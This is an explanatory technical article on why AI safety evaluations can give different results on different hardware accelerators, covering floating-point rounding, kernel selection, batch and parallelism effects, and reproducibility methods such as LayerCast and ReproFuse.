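# Reproducibility of AI safety evaluations across different hardware accelerators

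## Why the same model can answer differently on different chips

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when someone asks it for something harmful, or when it has a chance to do harm on its own. The evaluation has four parts: a set of prompts, the model that answers them, a grader that labels each answer (as a refusal or as compliance, for instance), and a score, usually the share of answers with a given label. The grader can be a person, a rule that searches for apologetic phrases, or a second language model. A safety monitor is a classifier or language model that reads live traffic, including both what users send and what the deployed model writes back. It blocks the exchange or alerts a human when the score it assigns passes a threshold.

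AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A model is often tested on a different accelerator from the one that runs the product. A developer may test on whichever GPUs are idle, then serve the finished model from a mixed fleet. An outside evaluator uses what it can rent, and a monitor may run on older, cheaper chips because it has to read everything. Mixed fleets are now common. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it has "never retired" a server with NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that developers also change hardware to save money and to avoid depending on one vendor.

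An evaluation is reproducible across accelerators if its result stays the same when the model runs on a different one. Copying the model's weights and the prompts exactly does not guarantee this, because chips and their software round and add numbers differently.

### From a rounded sum to a different answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The inference engine, the software that loads the model and generates its output, then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), the engine always picks the most probable token. This involves no deliberate randomness, so the same prompt would give the same text every time, on any chip, if the computed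 logits were always identical.

The expectation fails because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. BF16, a 16-bit format in common use for running language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, give the resulting gaps: neighbouring BF16 numbers lie 0.0078125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. The gap doubles each time the numbers double, so between 256 and 512 it is 2, and BF16 has no way to write 257. Now add one to 256 twice, grouping the sum in two ways:

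- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In (256 + 1) + 1, the first sum is 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is zero, so 257 is rounded to 256. The same thing happens when the second 1 is added. In 256 + (1 + 1), the two 1s are added first, and their sum is large enough to bring the total to 258. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

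Wider formats reduce the problem. FP32, which uses 32 bits, gives 258 both ways. But *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders gives results that differ in the last place in FP32 as well as in BF16. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals over 10,000 random shuffles.

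A language model mostly computes sums, and each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products. The kernel, the program that carries out the operation on the accelerator, divides this sum among many cores and then combines the partial results in an order called the reduction order. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. It multiplies the matching entries of two 100-by-100 matrices, one filled with 0.02 and the other with 0.005, and adds up the 10,000 products. The exact answer is 1, but in FP32 an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

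A discrepancy in the sixth or seventh decimal place can become a different answer because rounding can enlarge it and later layers carry it forward. Unlike in the 256 example, matrix hardware usually adds BF16 products in FP32, and the program rounds the total to BF16 before the next operation, as Fuadi and colleagues explain. Two chips may hold slightly different totals, but most of the time both round to the same BF16 value. Occasionally the totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and end up one BF16 step apart, which is 65,536 times the FP32 step. The next layer takes the rounded number as its input, and the difference can pass through dozens of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the difference can also change which sub-networks process the token.

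By the last layer, the logits have shifted slightly. This usually doesn't change the output, because the most probable token is far ahead of the second. Greedy decoding picks a different token only if the shift favors the second token and is larger than the decision margin, which is the gap between the top two tokens' scores. How often that happens depends on the model, the task and the number format. Yuan and colleagues recorded an example in their BF16 experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on NVIDIA L40S and A100 GPUs. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. Because every later token depends on the text so far, the two answers diverged from that point.

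Sometimes a single token determines the answer. Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The correct answer is "No". On an A100 with the SGLang engine, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On an H100 with the same engine but a different kernel library for attention, "Yes" and "No" tied at 49.99% each, and on an H100 with the TensorRT-LLM engine, "Yes" had a probability of 56%. The example shows how much probabilities can shift with the same weights and question, but it doesn't isolate the GPU's effect because the engine and attention library also varied. In a refusal test, a similar shift could determine whether the model starts with an apology or a set of instructions.

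### What comes from the chip

Modern accelerators do most of their matrix arithmetic in dedicated units, called tensor cores on NVIDIA chips and matrix cores on AMD chips. Neither vendor fully documents how these units round and add, so researchers infer it by feeding in carefully chosen numbers and examining the last bits of the output. The internals change with each generation. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports earlier experiments that found 24-bit accumulation on NVIDIA's V100, 25-bit on the A100 and 26-bit on the H100. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), which models eleven NVIDIA GPUs, found that the V100 sometimes gives different totals for products that look identical. One test gave 2.25 and another gave 2.25 plus about one four-millionth, apparently because the unit skips a clean-up step before it adds. In the reconstruction by *Hawkeye* (2026), tensor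 cores in the A100's generation, Ampere, multiply with extra internal digits, add in groups with the lowest bits cut off, and then round the result.

Researchers disagree about some details of how these chips do arithmetic. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of the matrix multiplication units in three generations of NVIDIA chips. The model confirms many earlier findings but contradicts reports that the units round toward zero when they accumulate. Evaluators have no official specification to consult to find out how a given chip will compute a sum.

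The clearest evidence that the matrix unit itself matters comes from Fuadi and colleagues, who ran the same multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210 in three ways. Between 93% and 98% of the outputs differed across the two chips when the multiplication used each vendor's own library or a kernel that fixed the order in which blocks of the matrix were combined. When the researchers bypassed the matrix units and added the products one at a time with ordinary scalar instructions, all 15,552 outputs matched to the last bit. The differences therefore come from the addition inside the matrix instruction, which no setting in a standard software framework controls.

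*Mind the Gap* compared the outputs of 100,000 automatically generated neural networks on a wider range of chips, from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Huawei and Apple. Outputs matched NVIDIA's 99.8% of the time on AMD chips and 99.6% on Intel chips. These rates are a limited guide to how language models behave, because a language model feeds each token it generates back in as input, so a thousand-token answer has a thousand chances to diverge.

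A stray disturbance can also corrupt a value in a GPU without stopping the program or raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) studies this by injecting faults into individual GPU instructions while a language model runs. Such a fault affects one device at one moment, so it may be the cause when two chips of the same type produce different results.

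### What comes from the software

An accelerator runs a model together with a compiler, libraries and an inference engine, and "platform" here means the whole combination. Several of the largest sources of variation are in the software, even where the chip influences them.

The most important cause is kernel selection. A vendor's library contains many kernels for the same matrix multiplication and picks one using rules of thumb about the chip and the shape of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the library may not pick the same kernel on two generations of GPU. Some software also autotunes, timing the candidates on the local machine and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, it chose the same configuration on all three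 GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

The number format is also a setting, and its label can be misleading. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a multiplication nominally in FP32 typically runs in TF32, which first cuts the inputs to ten stored significant bits. Users have to turn this off themselves, and the setting for doing so in PyTorch, the most common framework, has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits per number changes the model's arithmetic far more than any of this.

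Engines process several requests at once to save time, so batch size depends on what other requests the server is handling. A kernel may split its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. Thinking Machines demonstrates this with a few lines of code, in which multiplying one row by a matrix gives different numbers from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. Batch-invariant kernels remove this dependence by keeping the reduction order fixed, but they run slower.

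Large models do not fit on one chip. In tensor parallelism, the common way to divide a model within one server, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. In some layers, each GPU computes a separate part of the output. In others, each GPU computes a partial sum and the GPUs then add these together, so the number of GPUs changes how the sum is grouped. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the same competition mathematics prompts on one, two, four and eight GPUs gave different outputs in all four cases. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy varied by more than 4%. An evaluator who changes to a chip with less memory may also have to divide the model among a different number of GPUs, and can easily attribute to the chip a difference caused by the new split.

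Compilers and libraries change between versions. According to documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, NVIDIA guarantees that its matrix library will produce the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but not across versions of the toolkit. The same concern arises outside language models. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares runs of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, on TPUs, GPUs and CPUs. Its registered follow-up analyses include recompiling the program for the A100 and H100 and turning autotuning off on another GPU. It also cites a bug report about large differences between two ways of compiling a reduction on the same type of GPU. Compilers can also contain bugs, which do more damage than rounding.

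Engine defaults are the last of the software sources, and the easiest to overlook. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) describes the choice of engine as a previously undocumented source of variance in evaluations. Some defaults are unrelated to arithmetic. For example, the template that formats conversations for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the prompt, so an evaluation that runs past midnight gives the model different input on the second day. Cooper and colleagues found that the date change alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs, and they pinned the date before measuring anything.

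### Variation between runs and variation between setups

Results can differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The same setup may give different results when someone runs it twice, or two setups may each give the same results on every run but differ from each other, always in the same places.

Earlier research concentrated on repeat runs. In 2024 Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, examined GPU programs in which each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. They found that shuffling a list of 100,000 random 64-bit numbers changed the sum by as much as 3 × 10⁻¹³, while some correctness tests in computational chemistry allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴. They then summed each of 100 lists of a million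 numbers 10,000 times on GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, and found that how much the sums varied depended on the GPU family. For comparison, they used a Groq chip that executes its operations in a fixed order.

Many people carried this explanation over to language models. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, write that the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of the sum. Thinking Machines disputes this explanation. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives identical bits each time, and the ordinary computation of a language model's output contains no additions whose order depends on which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines argues that the model is deterministic and that users see varying answers because the batch size changes with the load on the server. The argument is convincing for a single GPU but does not cover every case. Zhang and colleagues list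 the operations that combine results from several GPUs as often nondeterministic, and Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that the company's matrix routines may give slightly different results from run to run.

A calculation that gives identical results on repeated runs on one chip may still give different results on another. One of NVIDIA's programming libraries lets developers choose between three levels of reproducibility when summing a list: no guarantee, identical results on repeated runs on the same GPU (the default), or identical results on different GPUs. The last option makes large sums take 20% to 30% longer on an H200, and it covers only simple reductions, not the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation.

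Cooper and colleagues measured variation both across GPU types and between repeated runs on one type, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the vLLM engine, BF16 and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced a different sequence of tokens on at least one pair among the A100, L40S and H100. Repeated runs on a single GPU type differed in 0% to 25% of comparisons, which the researchers attribute to changes in batch composition. The gap is large, but somewhat smaller than it looks, because the cross-GPU figure counts a problem if any of the three pairs disagrees, while the single-GPU figure counts each pair separately.

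Differences between setups are also consistent enough to identify the setup from its output. Wimbauer and colleagues trained a classifier on text produced at temperature 0 by 30 combinations of engine, attention library and NVIDIA GPU. With 113 prompts, the classifier identified all three components correctly every time. This consistency is a problem for evaluators because repeated runs on the same machines average out random variation but not a stable difference between setups. A laboratory that gets the same score ten times in a row can conclude that its setup is steady, but it still doesn't know what the score would be on another chip.

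### Five levels of agreement

Whether two platforms "agree" depends on what has to match. Five levels of agreement cover the cases that matter for a safety evaluation, from the strictest to the one closest to a decision.

| Level | Two runs agree when | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical bits | every number compared, such as every logit, is bitwise identical | nothing in those numbers |
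| 2. Identical tokens | the model writes the same text, token for token | logits and probabilities |
| 3. Identical verdicts | the grader gives each test item the same label, with no verdict flips | the wording of the answers |
| 4. Same score within a margin | the total scores differ by less than a margin fixed in advance | verdicts on individual items |
| 5. Same conclusion | the decision that rests on the score comes out the same way | the score itself |

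Identical logits lead to identical tokens under greedy decoding, and identical tokens lead to identical verdicts if the grader is consistent, which a language model running on an accelerator may not be. Agreement at a later level does not imply agreement at an earlier one. For example, a model could comply with 40 of 500 harmful requests on each of two chips, with only 30 of those requests in common. The scores would match, but 20 verdicts would differ. Agreement at level 4 does not guarantee agreement at level 5 either. If a developer's limit is 5% compliance, a model that complies 4.9% of the time on one chip and 5.1% on another passes on the first and fails on the second, even though the two scores may be equivalent within any sensible margin. Showing agreement at level 4 requires an equivalence test, which is a statistical test of whether two results differ by less than a chosen margin.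 Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because a small test will often miss a real one.

In the closest published precedent, Fuadi and colleagues compare an A100 and an MI210 by bitwise equality, size of logit differences, ranking of the top tokens, chosen tokens and task accuracy. Agreement can vary widely between these measures. For Jais, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, only 9.3% of logits were bitwise identical across the two vendors' chips, but 93.5% of complete responses, which averaged 12.5 tokens, were identical. For OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose responses were all 1,024 tokens long, 34% of responses were identical. Both the model and the response length differ between these cases, and Fuadi and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates, but shorter responses have fewer tokens that could differ.

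Whether a fix appears to work also depends on the level at which outputs are compared. When Fuadi and colleagues ran Jais on the AMD chip in FP32, the distance between the two chips' probability distributions fell by 37%. But the share of bitwise identical logits rose only from 9.3% to 11.2%, accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, and complete responses matched slightly less often than before, at 93.0%.

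## One model on twelve GPU configurations

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, measures how much a benchmark score can change when only the GPUs and the batch size change. The "know" and "have" example above comes from the same paper. The researchers tested every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), for a total of twelve configurations. They ran all twelve in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always with vLLM as the engine.

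Two of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they could produce up to 32,768 tokens. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly and had a limit of 2,048 tokens. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

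### How large the 9% is

The best-known result is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 with greedy decoding. The abstract reports up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in answer length. Both figures are standard deviations on AIME'24, with exact values of 9.15 percentage points and 9,190 tokens. The gap between the best and worst configurations is wider, because a standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.

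On the six A100 configurations, this model's AIME scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30. The paper doesn't list the individual L40S scores, but it reports a standard deviation of 13.47 points across three batch sizes on four L40S GPUs. The highest and lowest of those three scores must therefore be at least seven problems, or 23 points, apart.

AIME has only 30 problems, which explains much of this variation. Each problem counts for 3.33 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, where each problem counts for 0.2 points, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Outside AIME, no model's standard deviation in BF16 exceeded 2.31 points on any benchmark.

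The standard deviation of answer length doesn't depend on the number of problems in the same way, because the researchers computed it for each problem and then averaged. On AIME, the average was over 9,000 tokens for both reasoning models, 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 119 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Where the answers part

For each problem, Yuan and colleagues also recorded the first position where the twelve answers differed. The table shows two of the models.

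| Model and benchmark | Format | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Problems with differing answers | Average position of first difference (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | BF16 | 9.15 | 100% | 46 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 100% | 430 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0% | none |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | BF16 | 1.04 | 99.6% | 65 |
| | FP16 | 1.12 | 86.0% | 395 |
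| | FP32 | 0.12 | 5.8% | 1,826 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | BF16 | 0.94 | 77.6% | 38 |
| | FP16 | 0.34 | 36.0% | 285 |
| | FP32 | 0.13 | 9.2% | 1,510 |

FP16 uses as much memory as BF16 but stores ten bits after the leading digit instead of seven, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. Roughly as expected, the chosen token's probability on MATH500 fluctuated about seven times less in FP16 than in BF16 for the Qwen reasoning model. For the reasoning models, this mostly delayed the split between outputs. Accuracy on MATH500 became no steadier for the Qwen reasoning model, but for the Llama one its standard deviation fell by more than half, from 1.59 points to 0.73. FP16 also has a narrower range than BF16, so large intermediate values can overflow. When Fuadi and colleagues converted Jais to FP16 on an AMD MI210, it produced non-finite outputs, so they had to leave it out of that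 comparison.

FP32 nearly eliminated the differences, but was less effective on long programming answers. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench, answers still differed on 24% of problems for the Qwen reasoning model and 30% for the Llama reasoning model. They diverged late, after an average of 5,808 and 3,833 tokens respectively. The paper is inconsistent about how much difference remained under FP32. For the Qwen reasoning model on MATH500, the main text gives 2.2% and the appendix 5.8%.

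### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

To separate the effects of these three settings, Yuan and colleagues looked at the stretch of text before the answers part and measured how much the chosen token's probability varied between configurations. None of their tables changes the GPU type alone, but several hold some settings fixed and vary the rest. For the Qwen reasoning model on MATH500 in BF16, the standard deviation of that probability was:

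- 0.31 to 0.35 percentage points when only the batch size varied
- 0.36 to 0.39 points when the batch size and GPU count varied on one GPU type
- 0.34 to 0.38 points when the GPU type and count varied at a fixed batch size

Changing the type and number of GPUs therefore shifted the probabilities only slightly more than changing the batch size on the same machine. An evaluator who uses only A100s but doesn't fix the batch size removes little of the variation, at least for this model.

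The finer patterns are weaker. Probabilities varied less with a batch size of 32 than with 8 in 18 of 20 BF16 comparisons, by roughly a tenth. Using four L40S GPUs instead of two raised the variation in 16 of 20 comparisons, but on A100s the same change lowered it in 13 of 20. Probabilities varied more across the A100 configurations than across the L40S ones in all 20 comparisons, but the Qwen reasoning model's AIME accuracy varied about twice as much on the L40S (11.8 points against 5.4). Yuan and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy for any setting. They point out that a shift in probability need not change the chosen token, and that a changed token, such as "that" instead of "the", may leave the final answer correct.

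*CertiSum* (2026) describes a test that separated the effects of batch size and GPU count on AMD's MI350X. Qwen3-8B answered 32 general-knowledge questions in BF16, using 64 tokens for each. Compared with running each question alone on one GPU, a batch of four changed 3 of the 32 answers, and dividing the same batch among four GPUs changed 7. Each setup gave identical answers when rerun. Batch-invariant kernels would not have removed the effect of GPU count, since Zhang and colleagues found that they don't work when the number of GPUs changes.

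The individual card appears not to matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs on different physical cards of the same GPU model. Minor firmware differences also had no effect, but major updates to the kernel library changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. The comparison of A100, L40S and H100 by Cooper and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of GPU type alone.

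### Why reasoning models diverge more

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons: reasoning models often have very small decision margins, and their answers are so long that an early difference can grow into a different line of argument. The researchers cite earlier work in which longer outputs were less consistent.

Their BF16 results support the second reason more clearly than the first. On AIME, answers first differed after an average of 46 and 67 tokens for the two reasoning models, and 82 and 22 for the two direct models, so the reasoning models did not reliably split sooner. They differ from the direct models in how much they write afterwards. A direct model stops within 2,048 tokens, while a reasoning model may go on for another 30,000.

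Longer answers are not always more likely to diverge. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests this directly on two small models by changing the number format instead of the GPU. The average answer was 170 tokens long on GSM8K, a set of simpler mathematics problems, and 438 to 606 tokens on MATH500. The share of answers that diverged barely changed, from 41% to 44% for TinyLlama and from 31% to 30% for Llama-3.2-3B. If every token carried the same risk, tripling the length would have raised TinyLlama's 41% to about 80%. The study links divergence to the density of steps with a small decision margin.

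These findings are compatible if most divergences start at a few close calls between candidate tokens. In BF16, reasoning models reach one within roughly the first hundred tokens, so nearly every answer diverges early and extra length can't add many new divergences. In FP32, only the very closest calls can flip, and these are rare enough that a longer answer is more likely to contain one. That would explain why up to 30% of the reasoning models' hard programming problems still had differing answers in FP32, compared with 0% and 7% for the direct models. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, and the direct check on length stopped at about 600 tokens.

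### Sampling at random and averaging

Many evaluators sample each token at random according to its probability instead of using greedy decoding. They run every problem several times and report the average accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested this method at temperature 0.7 on the six A100 configurations, with 16 and then 64 answers per problem on AIME and four on MATH500.

Averaging over several sampled answers greatly reduced the variation between configurations. For the Qwen reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME score across configurations was 5.4 points with one greedy answer, 1.7 with 16 sampled answers and 0.4 with 64. The six averages over 64 answers all lay between 54.2% and 55.2%. On MATH500, averaging four sampled answers reduced the standard deviation from 1.1 points to 0.3.

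The researchers attribute the remaining variation largely to limited precision. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.25% on AIME in all six configurations with 64 answers per problem, which would be very unlikely unless the random draws were the same each time. This suggests that rounding acts much like a new random seed. Once rounding changes one token, the rest of the answer is effectively a fresh draw, so its effects average out over many answers.

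More precise formats did not always reduce variation. With 64 answers on AIME, the Qwen reasoning model varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems. They recommend random sampling with several runs, reported with error bars and average answer length. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

Averaging can't remove a shift that changes the probabilities the same way in every run. For example, a platform that made refusals slightly less likely would do so in all 64 answers. The sampling tests ran only on A100s, so they can't show whether the averages agree between GPU types.

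### LayerCast

Running a model entirely in FP32 doubles its memory use and, by the researchers' estimate, its running time. They propose LayerCast as a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. It works as follows:

1. The engine loads the model's weights in FP32.
2. It converts the weights and biases of the linear layers, which do the large matrix multiplications, to BF16 and keeps them in memory in that form.
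3. When the model reaches a layer, the engine converts that layer's weights back to FP32 and does the multiplication in FP32. It converts one weight matrix at a time, so the full set never occupies 32 bits per number.

Converting a BF16 weight to FP32 doesn't change its value, so the gain comes from keeping intermediate results in FP32 instead of rounding them coarsely to BF16 between operations.

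LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32. With the Qwen reasoning model, answers differed on fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 problems, and the AIME score was 43.3% in all six configurations. On the easy programming tasks, the model scored between 73.1% and 74.2%, a slightly wider range than in full FP32. Some divergence must remain because FP32 addition also depends on the order in which numbers are added. These tests also used only A100s. LayerCast leaves differences between GPU generations, which the next section covers.

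Sources disagree about how much LayerCast slows inference. In *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a plain-language summary of their study, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) call the slowdown modest. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, which proposes a competing method, reports large slowdowns for Qwen3-14B. With LayerCast in true FP32, the time per generated token rose from 108 to 1,332 milliseconds on an A100, from 42 to 547 on an H100 and from 55 to 243 on AMD's MI300X. The slowdowns were twelvefold and thirteenfold on the two NVIDIA GPUs because FP32 arithmetic bypasses their tensor cores. Memory use rose only from 28.1 to 29.6 GiB.

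LayerCast also has to run on both platforms under comparison, because a more accurate calculation on one chip won't necessarily match a coarsely rounded one on another. The FP32 run of Jais described in the previous section used the same kind of computation as LayerCast on an AMD MI210, while the reference outputs stayed in BF16. This brought the two chips' probabilities closer together, but when Fuadi and colleagues did the same with OLMoE, the mean squared difference between the logits rose by 13.5%.

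### What carries over to safety tests

Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and did not measure refusals. All their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and both GPU types came from NVIDIA. They caution that models above 70 billion parameters and other accelerators might behave differently.

The score on a safety test with 30 scenarios also changes by 3.33 points whenever one verdict flips, so a change of GPU or batch size could move it across a 5% limit on harmful behavior by flipping one or two verdicts. The closest match in content is a test of dangerous capabilities that requires a long technical solution and is graded on whether the solution works, such as a test of whether a model can write code that exploits a security flaw.

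Refusals are harder to predict from these results. A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, and in BF16 the twelve answers stayed identical for between 22 and 104 tokens on average, depending on the model and benchmark. Many short refusals might therefore be the same on all twelve configurations. But some answers may diverge much earlier than the average, and on a borderline request the top candidates for the first token may be nearly tied. If a reasoning model produces a chain of thought before it complies or refuses, that chain of thought will almost certainly differ between configurations in BF16 by the time the model reaches its answer. Later sections report tests that measured refusals directly.

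A model's chain of thought can change without changing its decision. The Qwen reasoning model in BF16 gave differing responses on 99.6% of MATH500 problems, but its accuracy on the six A100 configurations stayed between 85.4% and 88.6%. The paper doesn't report how many individual problems went from right to wrong or back, and some of those changes would cancel out in the total. A safety test would need the equivalent count of flipped verdicts.

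## Making results identical across three GPU generations

LayerCast makes the differences between GPUs small by computing in FP32, but each GPU still adds numbers in its own order. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications with the same inputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPU: an A100 (Ampere), an L40S (Ada) and an H100 (Hopper). With LayerCast, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most five millionths of the output's scale. Some pairs of GPUs matched on some multiplications, apparently because NVIDIA's library happened to use the same kernel for both.

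Cooper and colleagues then replaced the library's kernels with their own, called ReproFuse, and all seven multiplications matched to the last bit on all three GPUs. ReproFuse covers the model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic. It relies on IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point numbers and fixes the exact result of each basic operation, so GPUs that perform the same standard operations in the same order must produce the same outputs. According to NVIDIA's documentation on the standard, any CPU or GPU that supports FP32 would get the same results for an example sum, but adding the numbers in a different order would change the result.

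### The four rules

ReproFuse follows four rules, and the researchers tested each one by switching it off while keeping the other three.

The first rule is to use only the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, not its tensor cores. The ordinary units perform a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once, as the standard prescribes. When Cooper and colleagues used tensor cores with TF32, none of nine test multiplications matched on all three GPUs. The A100 and L40S always gave the same results as each other, but the H100's results always differed because its Hopper architecture uses a different TF32 instruction. Comparing only the A100 and L40S would have wrongly suggested that TF32 gives the same results on every generation. The largest error was also about 160 times greater with TF32. A variant that makes three TF32 passes restored the accuracy, but its results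 still differed between GPUs.

ReproFuse also does no tuning on the local machine. Its settings, such as the size of the blocks into which a kernel divides the matrices, depend only on the shape of the multiplication. It uses one group of settings for decoding, when the model generates one token at a time for each request, and another for prefill, when the model reads the prompt. When an autotuner chose the settings, seven of the nine multiplications still matched across GPUs, because most settings change only the schedule of the work. The exception is the number of parts into which the kernel splits each sum, which changes the bits of the result. An autotuner would also tend to undo the first rule, since it selected TF32 in 26 of 27 tests where that was an option, because TF32 is faster. On shapes from real models, the fixed settings took 1.4% longer than the best ones at the median and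 21.9% longer at worst.

Splitting the sums is necessary for speed. During decoding, a multiplication has few output numbers, so a kernel that computed each one on a single core would leave most of the GPU idle. Kernels therefore divide each long sum into segments and compute them in parallel. One common method adds each segment's total to the result as soon as that segment finishes. In most tests, this method gave 50 different results in 50 runs on the same GPU. ReproFuse chooses the number of segments from the length of the sum alone, and a second kernel adds the totals in a fixed order. This was slightly faster than adding them as they finished.

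The number of segments must not depend on the GPU. Cooper and colleagues tested a common rule that sets this number to keep all of a GPU's cores busy. For one multiplication, the rule gave 2 segments on the A100 (108 groups of cores), 8 on the L40S (142 groups) and 16 on the H100 (114 groups). Outputs differed between GPUs for four of the six decoding shapes tested.

The fourth rule is that a request's result must not depend on how many others share its batch. ReproFuse satisfies this rule during decoding for batches of up to 64 requests. With NVIDIA's standard library, the first request's numbers differed from the single-request result at every tested batch size above one, on all three GPUs. At 65 requests, ReproFuse switches to the prefill settings and the bits change, so an evaluator who runs batches of 32 on one GPU and 128 on another loses the guarantee of identical results.

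### From identical sums to identical answers

To test complete answers, Cooper and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24) and one science benchmark (GPQA-Diamond). They used vLLM, greedy decoding and a batch size of 32, with one GPU at a time and three seeds per setup. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one pair of GPUs produced different tokens. Each range gives the lowest and highest shares across the four benchmarks.

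| Model | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.81–86.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.81–100% | 0–0.51% | 0–0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.86–100% | 0–0.51% | 0% |

The non-zero percentages correspond to nine differences for LayerCast and one for ReproFuse, out of 6,141 cases (2,047 problems across four benchmarks, each run on three models). Eight extra differences would hardly affect an average score. They matter more to someone who has to reproduce a particular transcript exactly, because LayerCast doesn't guarantee that it will match.

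Changing the seed between runs on the same GPU never changed the tokens under either method. ReproFuse also left accuracy roughly unchanged. It matched LayerCast's scores on both Qwen3-4B tasks that the researchers compared, and its scores on Llama-3.2-3B differed from LayerCast's by one or two problems per benchmark.

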